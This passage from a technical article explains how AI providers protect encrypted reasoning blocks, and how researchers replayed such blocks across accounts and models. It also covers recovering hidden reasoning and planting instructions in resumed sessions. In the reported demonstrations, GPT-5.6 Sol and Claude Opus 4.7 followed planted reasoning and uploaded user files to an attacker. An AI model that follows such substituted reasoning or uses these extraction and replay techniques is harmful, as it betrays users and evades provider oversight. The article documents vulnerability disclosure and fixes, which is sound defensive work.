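Green found that altering the encrypted text produces an error. If a genuine item is in the wrong place, OpenAI's API instead removes it from the model's context, continues with the request, and lists the removal and its reason in the response. The reasons include a switch to a different organisation or model family and, starting with GPT-6.2, a change to the text that came before the item. Deleting whole items does not count as a change if the client leaves the remaining ones as they were. A developer who doesn't read the list might notice only that the model has become worse partway through a task.

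Some clients have received an error instead. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM, a program that distributes requests among several accounts. First requests succeeded, but follow-up requests failed whenever LiteLLM sent them to an account in a different organisation from the one that had produced the reasoning. According to OpenAI's error message, the encrypted content could not be verified because the organisation recorded in it did not match.

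The three engineers concluded that OpenAI encrypts each organisation's reasoning with a separate key. Green's experiments three months later seem to conflict with this, because blocks from one account worked in another. A server with a single key could produce the same error message if it compared the organisation number inside the block with that of the organisation making the request. But that check should have rejected Green's blocks too, unless OpenAI applied it only to some accounts or routes. Nobody has published an explanation for the conflicting results.

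LiteLLM's fix is a harmless example of an intermediary altering blocks on their way to the developer. LiteLLM now labels each encrypted item with the account that produced it. When the item comes back, LiteLLM uses the label to choose the matching account, then removes the label and forwards the original item to OpenAI.

### What Green inferred about the format

Much of what outsiders know about the design of these blocks comes from experiments. In May 2026, Green saw an error about a signature in a thinking block while setting up an AI agent. He reasoned that if Anthropic was protecting these blocks, tampering with them must matter, so he spent a weekend testing both companies' APIs.

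*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* gives two reasons for thinking that both companies use authenticated encryption. First, the random-looking string grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, which suggests that it contains the trace itself, because a reference to a record on the server would stay about the same length. Second, changing any part of the string produced an error, whereas encryption without authentication would usually have turned a small change into garbled text and passed it to the model.

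Anthropic now states in its documentation that the signature field holds the reasoning, which supports the first point. Later work by Panfilov and colleagues, who got models to write out the contents, also supports it. For 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers had reported.

Green found Anthropic's format much more complicated than the other, with several opaque fields that authenticate one another. One field is 64 bytes long, the same length as several common digital signatures, but his tests of it led him to think the block contains no real signature. He could change everything outside the opaque fields without causing an error. He doesn't say whether that included the readable summary, which Anthropic's guide now forbids clients to edit.

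He labels other details as guesses. For OpenAI, he assumed that the blocks follow Fernet, a public format that combines encryption with a message authentication code, and he calls his diagram of a GPT-5.5 block "partly a guess". For Anthropic, he noticed 12-byte values that look like nonces. Two widely used methods of authenticated encryption, GCM and one based on the cipher ChaCha, take nonces of that length. This suggests that Anthropic uses one of them, but doesn't confirm it or show which.

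Green adds that 12 bytes is probably a bit too short. The concern is that a server which picks nonces at random will eventually pick the same one twice. A 12-byte nonce has 2^96 possible values, so after n blocks under one key, the chance of at least one repeat is roughly

p ≈ n² / 2^97

The chance of a repeat, p, is about 1 in 160,000 for a trillion blocks and about 6% for a hundred trillion. Under either of the two methods, a repeat would leak information about the two hidden texts and could help somebody forge a tag. A provider can avoid this by changing its key regularly, since the block count restarts with each key. The risk therefore depends on how Anthropic chooses nonces, how many blocks it produces, and how long it keeps a key, which only Anthropic knows. Green found no repeat and no way to forge a block.

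### Google's thought signatures

Google's *Thought signatures*, the guide for users of the Gemini API, describes a "thought signature" as an encrypted representation of the model's thought process. The API attaches it to another piece of the response, such as a passage of text or a function call (Google's term for a tool call). The client has to return each signature in the piece where it arrived. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, the version for business customers, warns developers not to merge a piece that has a signature with one that doesn't, because the signature's position shows the model where the thought belongs.

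For Gemini 3 models, the API strictly enforces the return of signatures only for function calls in the current turn. The turn begins at the most recent user message with ordinary content, such as text; tool results don't count. Each time the model called functions after that message, the first call must have its signature, or the API rejects the request. This applies even when Gemini 3 Flash is set to its minimal level of thinking.

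In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. Gemini calls a flight-status tool, and the API attaches a signature to that call. The client runs the tool and reports that the flight is delayed until noon. Gemini then calls a taxi tool for 10 a.m., and the API attaches a second signature. When the client reports that the booking succeeded, it has to include both signatures. The user's next message starts a new turn, and the server stops checking for either signature.

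If Gemini calls several functions at once, only the first call has a signature. In another of Google's examples, a user asks about the weather in Paris and London, and only the call for Paris has a signature. The client must return both calls before both results. Alternating calls and results also produces an error.

When a text response contains no function call, the API may attach a signature to its last part. Omitting this signature from later requests causes no error, but Google recommends returning it because the model may otherwise perform worse. Google Cloud also exempts Gemini 3 Pro Image, which makes and edits pictures. Earlier Gemini models were less strict about function calls than Gemini 3.

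### The purpose of Google's check

Developers sometimes need to give Gemini a function call that it never made, such as when their own software ran the function automatically or when they move a conversation over from another company's model. These calls have no Google signature, so Google publishes fixed values that developers can put in the signature field to skip the check. Google strongly discourages adding such calls when developers can avoid it, and Google Cloud calls skipping the check a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

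Google's signature check looks much more like protection against mistakes than against attacks. It can't be there to stop a determined attacker, because any client can turn it off with a value from a public guide. Google Cloud compares the signature to a "save state" because the model stops reasoning while it waits for a tool, and without the signature it loses the steps that led to the call. Google says it made Gemini 3 stricter to improve performance with function calls. That also explains why the rule covers only the current turn, while the model is still working on a task, and why a missing signature on finished text causes no error.

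Skipping Google's signature check lets a client present a function call as Gemini's with no reasoning behind it. That doesn't mean Google would accept false reasoning inside a signature, because putting chosen words into the hidden trace requires a valid encrypted block, which can't be made without Google's key. Panfilov and colleagues describe the blocks of all three companies as authenticated, and infer that one purpose is to prevent manipulated reasoning from steering the model. But Google's guides cover missing signatures, not altered ones, and Green did not test Google's API.

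An attacker who wants to influence Gemini can easily avoid the encrypted block. Brůna and colleagues put their false reasoning in Gemini's visible answer, where no signature applies. An invented function call could also mislead the model about what it has already done, and Google's exemption is meant to let developers supply invented calls for good reasons.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish a comparable value. They have little need to, because their newest models can continue from a history that contains no reasoning. Their checks establish only that a block presented as the provider's own reasoning is genuine, which is enough to stop a client from rewriting the trace. Both companies present their newest restrictions as defences against distillation, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, and not against steering.

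### DeepSeek's plain-text reasoning

DeepSeek returns the reasoning as readable text in a field next to the answer. According to its developer guide, *Thinking Mode*, if the model did not use a tool, the client can leave the reasoning out of later requests, and the API ignores it if the client includes it. If the model did use a tool, the client must send the reasoning back in full with every later request, or the API returns an error.

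The guide mentions no signature, tag or other way of telling whether the returned text is the original. In its example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model calls a tool to get the date and then writes in its reasoning that today is April 19, 2026, so tomorrow is April 20. The client must send that sentence back with the next request. If the client changed April 20 to April 21, the field would still be present and contain text, and nothing in the documented rules would let the server detect the change.

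ClawHub's *DeepSeek V4 Reasoning Bug*, a troubleshooting note for users of the AI agent OpenClaw, suggests that DeepSeek's server checks only that the reasoning field is present. According to the note, DeepSeek rejected requests if the field was missing or the client had moved the reasoning into the answer, but accepted an empty field. This is a single report about one model, and it conflicts with DeepSeek's instruction to return the reasoning in full. If it is right, a client can delete the model's reasoning as well as rewrite it.

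DeepSeek also lets clients supply reasoning that the model never wrote, so an attacker doesn't have to defeat a check to do this. DeepSeek's technical reference, *Chat Completions API*, still listed this as a beta feature in November 2026, for use with a prefilled answer. Brůna and colleagues used this combination in their most successful attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

DeepSeek has less reason than the others to hide its models' reasoning, since it publishes the weights of models such as V4 Flash and anyone who runs them can read the trace. If DeepSeek added a tag to the readable text to detect edits, the feature for supplying reasoning would need an exemption much like Google's.

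### Refusing prefilled answers

An earlier Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling, or writing the start of Claude's answer, to skip introductions, get answers in a fixed format such as JSON, and keep Claude in character during role-play. Since Claude 4.6, the API has returned an error when a request ends with the start of an answer. Anthropic now directs developers to other tools, including instructions in the system prompt and a setting that forces the output into a given structure.

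People who use Claude through other companies also encounter the refusal. Databricks offers Claude through its own service, and a developer named cormierjohn reported the error with Claude Opus 4.7 on the company's forum, in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. According to the error message, the conversation must end with a user message.

That rule is much simpler than tamper evidence. The server checks only who the last message is supposed to come from, so it needs no key, tag or record of what the model wrote. The rule also covers less, since a client can still invent an entire earlier reply from Claude as long as a user message follows it. But the client can't make Claude continue from the middle of a sentence, which accounted for most of the danger in the experiments with prefilled openings.

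Older Claude models remain an exception. Panfilov and colleagues found in July 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accepted prefilled answers, and Anthropic still listed both models that October. Haiku 4.5 resisted prefilled openings in the experiment by Brůna and colleagues, which did not include Sonnet 4.5.

According to Brůna and colleagues, when a client supplies the start of an answer (a prefill), OpenAI's two main endpoints (the addresses to which clients send requests) return no error but start a fresh answer. OpenAI does accept earlier assistant messages as part of the conversation history. One sample in its guide includes two assistant messages that the developer wrote in advance. In them, the assistant promises to inspect some logs and then reports the cause of a fault. The model treats both as finished messages and replies to the user's next one. Brůna and colleagues did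 not attack an OpenAI model, so their observation doesn't show how one would respond to a prefill that got through.

Google's position is the least clear. Brůna and colleagues found that the main endpoint for Gemini 3, which uses Google's own request format, no longer accepted prefilled answers. They also found that the same model still continued from prefilled answers sent to Google's compatibility endpoint, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format so that developers can switch to Gemini without rewriting their software.

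All of Gemini's high success rates in the experiment came through the compatibility endpoint. Google could have blocked those prefills by applying its main endpoint's rule there too, without changing the model or its thought signatures. This kind of gap is common in software security, where a company closes one route but leaves an older or more convenient one open.

Google may not have completely closed the main route either. Panfilov and colleagues ran their controlled tests of Gemini through Google AI Studio and reported that, as of July 2026, every Gemini model they tested accepted a prefilled answer. The two teams may have used different endpoints or models, or Google may have changed its rules between the tests. Brůna and colleagues told the affected companies about the problem on May 20, 2026, and no later published test shows whether Google has acted on it.

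DeepSeek still offers prefilling to any customer. Its November 2026 reference describes a setting that forces the model to begin its answer with the client's text. Like the option to supply reasoning, this setting is a beta feature.

The table shows the position of each provider according to its latest available documentation and the 2026 tests.

| Provider | Altered reasoning | Omitted reasoning | Prefilled answer |
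|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Error for a change to the encrypted trace or the readable summary | Newest models accept a history with every block removed; manual mode requires a block at the start of the final assistant turn | Error from Claude 4.6 on; Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accepted it in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Error when Green altered the encrypted text in May 2026 | Guide asks for reasoning items after tool calls but lists no error; developers reported errors with earlier models | Main endpoints start a fresh answer instead of continuing |
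| Google | Guides give no rule for an altered signature; Panfilov and colleagues describe the blocks as authenticated | Gemini 3: error for function calls in the current turn, unless the developer skips the check; no error for text | Gemini 3's main endpoint refused it and the compatibility endpoint accepted it when Brůna and colleagues tested them; Panfilov and colleagues found all tested Gemini models accepting it in July 2026 |
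| DeepSeek | No documented check; clients can edit the text or supply their own | Error after a tool call if the field is missing; ClawHub reports that an empty field passes | Accepted as a beta feature |

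## Genuine reasoning blocks replayed in another conversation

An attacker who can't alter a protected block may still be able to replay it. In a replay, the client sends back an unaltered block in a place where the model did not produce it, such as someone else's conversation or a request to a different model. A check that only detects alterations will accept the block, because its text and tag still match. In mid-2026, researchers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted blocks from other conversations.

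The toy check described earlier has the same gap. Suppose a shopper tells an agent that it may buy anything, and the model's trace contains the words "pay without asking". With the same letter sums and secret key, the tag is 35. Somebody then copies the trace and its tag into the conversation of a shopper who wants to approve every purchase. The provider recomputes the tag, gets 35 again, and accepts the trace, although the model wrote it about a different customer.

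### Green's replay tests

For *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green sent unaltered blocks back in the wrong order, in different conversations and from different accounts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returned an error. OpenAI also accepted blocks in requests to a different model, but Green writes that the Claude models "got fussy about this".

Green inferred from these results that each company was probably using one global key. That is the simplest explanation, but a company with many keys could produce the same results. If a block's header identifies its key, a server could find the right key for any customer's block without checking whether the block belongs to the account making the request.

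The number of keys matters more for secrecy. If a company has only one key, anyone who steals it can read every customer's blocks. Green points out that this affects customers in zero-retention mode too, since their reasoning is encrypted under the same rarely changed key as everyone else's.

The lack of an error doesn't prove that the model read the replayed block. The server might decrypt a block and then leave it out of the model's context, as happened to reasoning from previous turns with older Claude models. Green ran many experiments, and the model usually gave no sign of having read the block, but occasionally it did. In his clearest example, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one conversation. Green replayed the block in a new conversation on a different account, and the same number appeared in the model's answer without prompting.

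He could not turn this into much of an attack. When he had asked the model to think about a secret without revealing it, the model mostly kept the secret in the new conversation too. He reports no success rates and calls the project mostly disappointing. Still, the result with the social security number shows that reasoning from one customer's account could influence an answer given to another customer.

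### What worked at each provider in July 2026

Panfilov and colleagues tested Green's finding more systematically in early July 2026. They distinguish three kinds of compatibility. Session compatibility lets a user reorder blocks or reuse them in another conversation. User compatibility lets one customer use another customer's blocks, and model compatibility lets one model use blocks that a different model produced. For the model tests, they counted a pair of models as compatible only if the receiving model responded to the block's content, which is stricter than checking that no error occurred.

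| Provider | Another conversation | Another account | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted | Accepted | Worked for every pair tested, except that blocks from Claude Fable 5 worked only in Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Accepted | GPT-5.6 models could use one another's blocks and those of earlier models; earlier models could use only their own |
| Google | Accepted | Accepted, according to the paper | Worked for every pair among the six models in the main test |

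The evidence that blocks work across accounts is weakest for Google. The paper states that users could interchange blocks at all three providers, and its large test on other people's sessions was meant to include Gemini. But in the published breakdown of that test, every block came from a GPT or Claude model. Outside the main test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also did not respond to reasoning from the older Gemini 2.5 series.

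The results for Claude differ from Green's. He had trouble moving blocks between Claude models in May, but nearly every pairing worked in the July tests. He doesn't list the pairs he tried, so the two teams may have tested different models, or Anthropic may have changed its rules in between.

Some of this compatibility was useful to customers. They could switch to a cheaper model partway through a conversation without losing the earlier reasoning, and they could shorten or rearrange a long history. Providers could also redirect a request to another model automatically. There are fewer good reasons to accept a block from a stranger's account, although anyone who resumes a stranger's published session relies on this.

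The exceptions at Anthropic and OpenAI protected secrecy much more than integrity. Fable 5 could use reasoning from all the other Claude models, but none of them could use its reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from older models, but the older models could not use theirs. An attacker therefore couldn't move reasoning from these newer models into an older one, but could still move an older model's reasoning into them.

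Because reasoning blocks work across accounts and models, Panfilov and colleagues were able to recover hidden reasoning from all three providers as readable text. Such recovery also weakens the protection that hiding the reasoning gives when a model works through harmful material but leaves it out of its answer. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8's visible answer about car theft contained only advice for manufacturers, but the recovered reasoning described weaknesses that thieves exploit.

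### What the reasoning in public sessions revealed

People who publish an agent's session can't read its protected blocks, so they can't tell whether one of them repeats a password. To find out how often this happens, Panfilov and colleagues recovered the reasoning from the 6,708 public sessions they had collected. Of the 315,320 blocks, 237,209 came from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models.

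They used a language model to search the recovered text in two passes. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged anything that might be sensitive. Much of this was harmless, such as dummy passwords or setting names without values. In the second, they tried to pick out the real secrets and personal details. The paper reports totals from several stages.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 315,320 | Reasoning blocks recovered from the 6,708 sessions |
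| 27,165 | Blocks that the first pass flagged |
| 6,950 | Flagged blocks that the second pass judged |
| 1,028 | Judged blocks with at least one real sensitive item, or 0.3% of all blocks |
| 328 | Sessions with at least one real sensitive item, or 4.9% of all sessions |
| 912 | Distinct items in the three main categories, including those from benchmark runs: 367 pieces of personal information, 182 credentials and 363 technical identifiers |
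| 704 | Distinct items of every category from genuine user sessions, leaving out benchmark runs |
| 64 | Items among the 704 that appeared only in the hidden reasoning |

The 704 items from genuine user sessions include 126 credentials: 62 API keys (which give software access to a paid or private service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. The total rises to 182 credentials when benchmark runs, in which the agent is taking a test, are included. Some benchmarks give the agent an invented person's name, address, passport and payment card, so leaking these harms nobody. Excluding benchmarks also reduces the personal information from 367 items to 204.

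About 40% of the 704 items are file or repository paths, which are usually much less sensitive than a password. The second pass was supposed to exclude file paths. But it was also supposed to mark a whole group of values as real if any one of them was, which may be why the paths were included.

The true number of leaks could be higher or lower than reported. The second pass judged only about a quarter of the flagged blocks, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. About 15% of the judged blocks contained a real item. If the remaining flagged blocks did so at the same rate, the total would be about 4,000 blocks instead of 1,028. However, the second pass also counted doubtful cases. It counted well-formed keys even if, according to the text, they had been revoked, so some of the 62 API keys may not work.

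The recovered text could also contain copying errors. In Panfilov and colleagues' summary of the research, 82% to 89% of recovered traces, depending on the provider, were within 5% of the original length. That is good evidence that the text was mostly complete, but comparing lengths would not reveal a single wrong character, which is enough to make a key useless.

Of the 704 leaked items, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the session, so anyone could have found them without using a protected block. The other 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning and included 11 API keys and 2 passwords. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some of these came from the model's memory of earlier work, and that users had removed others from the visible text before publishing.

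The researchers argue that the 64 understate the problem, because all 62 keys would still have been in the reasoning even if every user had cleaned the visible text. Asking the model to clean the text can itself put keys in the reasoning. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex listed in its reasoning the API keys it had to remove before the user made a repository public. Editing these blocks would have made them invalid, so the only safe course was to delete them. The researchers advise anyone who has already shared a session with its blocks to assume that others have seen any secrets the model handled.

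They expect private logs, such as those from companies' own systems, to contain many more secrets than public ones, but they did not measure this. Their expectation is plausible, since people are more careful with what they publish.

### A planted instruction in a resumed session

The leaks compromise secrecy, but replay also undermines integrity, because it lets an attacker considerably influence what a model's reasoning contains without breaking any encryption. In their own conversation, the attacker can lead the model to write a trace that adopts a malicious instruction, which is hijacked thinking. The provider encrypts and authenticates that trace like any other. When the attacker moves the block into someone else's conversation, it becomes substituted reasoning, even though a model from the same provider wrote every word.

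The likely victims are people who resume sessions that others have published. They see the instruction only as encrypted text, as does monitoring software that reads the visible conversation. The provider could decrypt and inspect the block, but a check for alterations would find none.

Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. First, they used a reasoning block from o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, that contained an instruction to send copies of presentations to an attacker's server. They placed the block in a new conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to that server, although the visible request hadn't mentioned an upload.

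The second demonstration was closer to real use. It started from a long record of Claude Opus 4.7 working on PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can carry out the later stages of training a language model. Near the end of the record, the researchers inserted a reasoning block from Claude Haiku 4.5 containing an instruction to keep notes on the research methods in a file and upload the file after every update. When the researchers resumed the session as a victim would, Opus 4.7 uploaded the file after every change.

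These results show that the attack was possible in July 2026 on models from two providers. They don't show how reliable it was, because the paper describes one success in each setting and doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate. The researchers argue that a model is likely to trust a planted block more because it looks like the model's own earlier reasoning. But they didn't try the same instruction in a visible message, so it's unclear how much placing it in a reasoning block contributed.

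Other experiments with substituted reasoning are inconclusive. False reasoning alone had almost no effect in the tests by Brůna and colleagues, but it was very effective in those by Chen and colleagues. Both teams were mainly trying to get models to comply with requests that safety training teaches them to refuse. A planted instruction to back up a file looks like ordinary work, so it may well succeed more often than an instruction to do something plainly dangerous.

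The victim could not see the instruction but could have seen its effects. The first script contained the upload code, and an agent that sends a file to a server normally leaves a record of the command. A user who read the script, or a monitor that checked where the agent was sending data, could have noticed the upload, though the researchers tested neither. A user who noticed would still have had trouble finding the cause, because the visible conversation contained no trace of the instruction.

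### How the companies responded

Green reported his results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing them on May 29, 2026. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them. He sent his scripts, but by then it was too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in replays or in the information that a block's length reveals, though it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Green found this reasonable, except for the reliance on developers, but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other conversations and accounts.

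Panfilov and colleagues write that "the providers" did not acknowledge any security implications, but by Green's account only Anthropic gave that answer. OpenAI's reply was about whether the behaviour existed. Replay between accounts had been public knowledge for more than two months when Panfilov and colleagues' paper appeared in August.

Other people were trying to obtain hidden reasoning at about the same time as Panfilov and colleagues were running their tests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated interactions with its models and did not break its encryption. The company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption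 bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link.

Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings before publication to the three providers and to Microsoft and Hugging Face. This time all three providers acknowledged the report and changed how they validate blocks. The attacks then stopped working, and by August 2026 the researchers could not reproduce their recovery of hidden reasoning at any of the three. They did not publish a new version of their compatibility tests, so it is unclear which replays each provider now refuses.

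*Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) independently confirmed that the original attack had stopped working on OpenAI's models in August. It also reported a different vulnerability that exposed their hidden reasoning. OpenAI fixed it on October 23.

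## Tying a reasoning block to its conversation, account and model

To refuse a replayed block, the server has to know where the model produced it. Binding means recording a block's origin when the provider seals it, then comparing that record with the request when the block returns. The account is easy to check because the server already knows which account is making the request. The conversation is harder to check because customers often have good reasons to shorten it, branch it or move it to another model. Panfilov and colleagues published a design in August 2026 that tries to allow for such changes. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all documented their own checks.

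### Account, session and previous block

In the design, the server puts the customer's account identifier in a block's associated data when it seals the block. Any change to that data would make decryption fail. When the block comes back, the server compares the identifier with the account that sent the request and rejects the block if they differ. This check needs no database. Panfilov and colleagues call it the simplest and cheapest fix, and write that it is unclear why providers had left such identifiers out.

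The most thorough check on a conversation would cover everything before the block. The researchers advise against this because it would interfere with three things customers do: branching a conversation to try different continuations, compacting it (replacing or removing old turns to save space), and switching to a cheaper model partway through. They propose tying each block only to its session and to the block immediately before it:

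τ_{n+1} = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(τ_n ∥ salt_2) ∥ salt_1)

H is a hash function, and ∥ joins data end to end. user_id and session_id identify the account and the conversation, and τ_n is the reasoning in block n. The server hashes τ_n, hashes the result together with the two identifiers, and puts the final value in the associated data of block n + 1.

A salt is an extra value mixed into a hash. A secret salt would prevent someone from checking guesses at the hidden reasoning by hashing each one and looking for a match. Panfilov and colleagues don't explain what their two salts are for or say whether the provider keeps them secret. They also use τ a little loosely, for a block's reasoning on the right (τ_n) and for a hash on the left (τ_{n+1}), so the example below uses R for reasoning and A for the hash attached to a block.

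### What the chain detects in a three-turn conversation

Suppose a customer asks an agent to look for duplicates in a folder of invoices. In her second message she tells it not to delete anything from 2024, and in her third she tells it to go ahead. The model reasons once in each turn, producing R_1, R_2 and R_3. The server attaches a hash to the second block and another to the third:

A_2 = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(R_1 ∥ salt_2) ∥ salt_1)

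A_3 = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(R_2 ∥ salt_2) ∥ salt_1)

When she sends a fourth message, her client returns all three blocks. The server decrypts them, recomputes both hashes and compares them with the attached values.

If somebody alters the second block, its own tag fails to verify, so the chain isn't needed. The chain helps when somebody replaces that block with a genuine one from another conversation. The replacement decrypts correctly, but its reasoning isn't R_2, so A_3 doesn't match.

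If somebody changes "2024" to "2023" in the customer's second message and leaves the reasoning blocks alone, both hashes still match, because the formula as printed contains only reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues describe the chain as binding each user turn as well, and elsewhere they suggest including the exact prompt and the earlier conversation in the authentication check. To catch this edit, τ would have to cover the visible messages too.

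If somebody sends the whole conversation from another account, the server recomputes the hashes with that account's identifier, and neither matches. Simply comparing the account identifiers would already have been enough to reject the blocks.

Finally, suppose the client has dropped the second turn to save space. The server finds R_1 in front of the third block, where A_3 requires R_2, so the check fails. The failure doesn't show whether the customer was saving space or somebody was hiding the customer's instruction about 2024.

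### Letting customers remove old turns

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a scheme like theirs could have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1, reasoning ordinality | The server can verify that a block came before any later block that depends on it |
| P2, full reasoning integrity | The server can verify that each block directly follows its original predecessor, with none missing in between |
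| P3, leak monitoring | The provider continuously compares published or reported text with decoded reasoning that turns up in support requests and abuse reports, and flags the account involved |
| P4, non-replayability | The server never accepts the same block twice, in the same session or another one |

Dropping the second turn violates P2 but not P1, since the third block still comes after the first. The researchers don't try to guarantee P2 for a whole conversation, because removing a block from the middle would force the provider to recompute every later hash. They recommend arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it.

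For four blocks with hashes h_1 to h_4, the tree looks like this:

h_12 = H(h_1 ∥ h_2)

h_34 = H(h_3 ∥ h_4)

root = H(h_12 ∥ h_34)

If the client drops the first two turns, the provider needs to keep only h_12 and the root. When the third and fourth blocks come back, the server hashes them to get h_34, combines it with h_12 and compares the result with the root. A match shows that both blocks are original and in order, with nothing missing between them, and that the removed turns came first. The provider therefore gets P1 throughout, and P2 for any unbroken run of surviving blocks.

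The savings grow with the length of the conversation. The public agent sessions that the researchers collected averaged about 47 blocks. If a client dropped the oldest 40, two hashes could stand in for them, one covering 32 blocks and the other 8. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the two hashes would total 64 bytes. The tree also handles branching, because a new branch can start from the existing hashes and grow separately. Switching to another model also counts as a branch.

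The provider still has to store those few hashes, so the API is no longer completely stateless. P4 would require a record of every block the server has accepted, and it is hard to reconcile with how these APIs work. In the invoice conversation, the client returns the first block with the second message and again with the third, so a server that accepted each block only once would reject the third message. The researchers may have meant that a block should never be accepted in a second place, but they don't discuss the problem.

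### Replay of a whole conversation

Panfilov and colleagues admit that their chain doesn't stop someone from replaying an entire conversation in order. Clients of a stateless API normally resend the history, so such a replay looks just like a customer continuing the conversation. The session identifier doesn't help much, because the server relies on the client to identify the conversation, whereas it can check an account identifier against the credentials sent with the request.

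The researchers argue that the chain still makes attacks considerably harder, because the attacker needs a full session rather than one captured block. Any damage would also be smaller and easier to audit.

How serious this gap is depends on whose conversation it is. The account check would reject the planted instruction in the previous section, because the planted block came from a different account than the victim's. A customer who replays their own session passes both checks, and may be trying to get a model to write out its hidden reasoning. The researchers treat that as a training problem and recommend teaching models to refuse such requests even when the block is valid.

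No new format can protect blocks already in circulation, because they contain no record of the account or session. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old keys and refuse anything sealed with them. This would make the reasoning in published sessions permanently unreadable, but it would also prevent customers from resuming old work. They therefore suggest a transition period in which the server accepts both formats, and a service that reseals archived sessions for customers who can show they own them.

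### Storing the reasoning on the provider's servers

A provider could avoid most of this by keeping the reasoning in its own database and sending the client a random identifier for looking it up, instead of the block itself. Panfilov and colleagues write that this rules out replay and extraction altogether, but requires more storage and a much more complicated API.

That slightly overstates the protection, because a client can also send an identifier in the wrong place. The server still has to check that the account owns the reasoning, and if clients can assemble a history from separate pieces, it has to check the position too. OpenAI's API allowed this kind of assembly. In *Requests API does not support manual context management?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer returned a reasoning item in a history they managed themselves. The server couldn't find the item by its identifier because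 storage was off. Still, these checks are much easier when the server can compare against the original conversation.

Storage also makes it harder for customers to take a conversation elsewhere, because OpenAI refuses to return encrypted reasoning for responses it stores. A developer complained in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* that this prevented them from switching projects partway through a conversation or resuming one after 30 days.

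Anthropic's message threads avoid that problem by keeping the conversation on the server, but they don't last long enough to replace protected blocks. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use. A client that wants to continue the next day needs its own copy of the history, including the blocks.

One reason to have the client store the reasoning is that some customers require the provider to retain nothing. That reason is weaker for Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and their Mythos counterparts unless it expressly authorises an exception. Storing the reasoning with the provider would still require a database that can return it within a fraction of a second, but the privacy objection to such a database would be smaller for these models.

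The provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this. Deletion would leave no old reasoning to replay or leak, but the model would start each turn without its earlier reasoning.

### Anthropic's prefix check

Anthropic chose the thorough check that Panfilov and colleagues advise against. Its "preserved thinking" ties a thinking block to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and every earlier message. Anthropic introduced this prefix check with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Whether a customer has to comply depends on the model and the age of the account.

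| Model | Launch in 2026 | Prefix check for accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Prefix check for older accounts | Blocks work only in the account that produced them, or a linked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default | Yes |
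| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Enforced | Not enforced by default | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Enforced | Enforced | Yes |

Where Anthropic enforces the check, a changed history produces an error by default. Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead. The model then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists what the API removed. For older accounts, the server also runs the check but passes failing blocks to the model unchanged. Since 14 September, developers have been able to see these blocks listed in the response, so they can find where their own software edits the history before opting in to enforcement.

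Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. That order makes less sense as a defence against poisoned sessions, because the victim's account may not be new. A long-time Claude user who resumes a stranger's session on Opus 5.5 gets no account check and, by default, no enforced prefix check. The changes Anthropic had made to its validation by August may cover this case, but the company has not described them.

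In the invoice conversation, the prefix check would catch the edit that the published formula misses. Her second message comes before the second and third blocks, so changing "2024" to "2023" would invalidate both. Dropping the second turn would also invalidate the third block. To address the compaction problem, Anthropic has since 14 September let developers ask the API to summarise older messages in a signed block, then send that block in their place. According to Anthropic, reasoning can stay valid in recent turns that the client keeps word for word. OpenAI also offers compaction and returns the result as an encrypted item.

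The prefix check does not cover the part of a conversation after the newest thinking block. In the earlier Paris weather example, the model's thinking block comes before its tool call. Anthropic describes the check as covering what came before a block, so it would not detect that the client had changed Paris to London in the tool call. When the model produces its next block, the server ties that block to the history it received, which contains London. After that, changing London back to Paris would cause the error.

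A developer can invent replies and put them in Claude's place at the start of a conversation. A later reasoning block can show that nobody has changed those replies since the model produced the block, but it can't show that Claude wrote them.

### Anthropic's account and model rules

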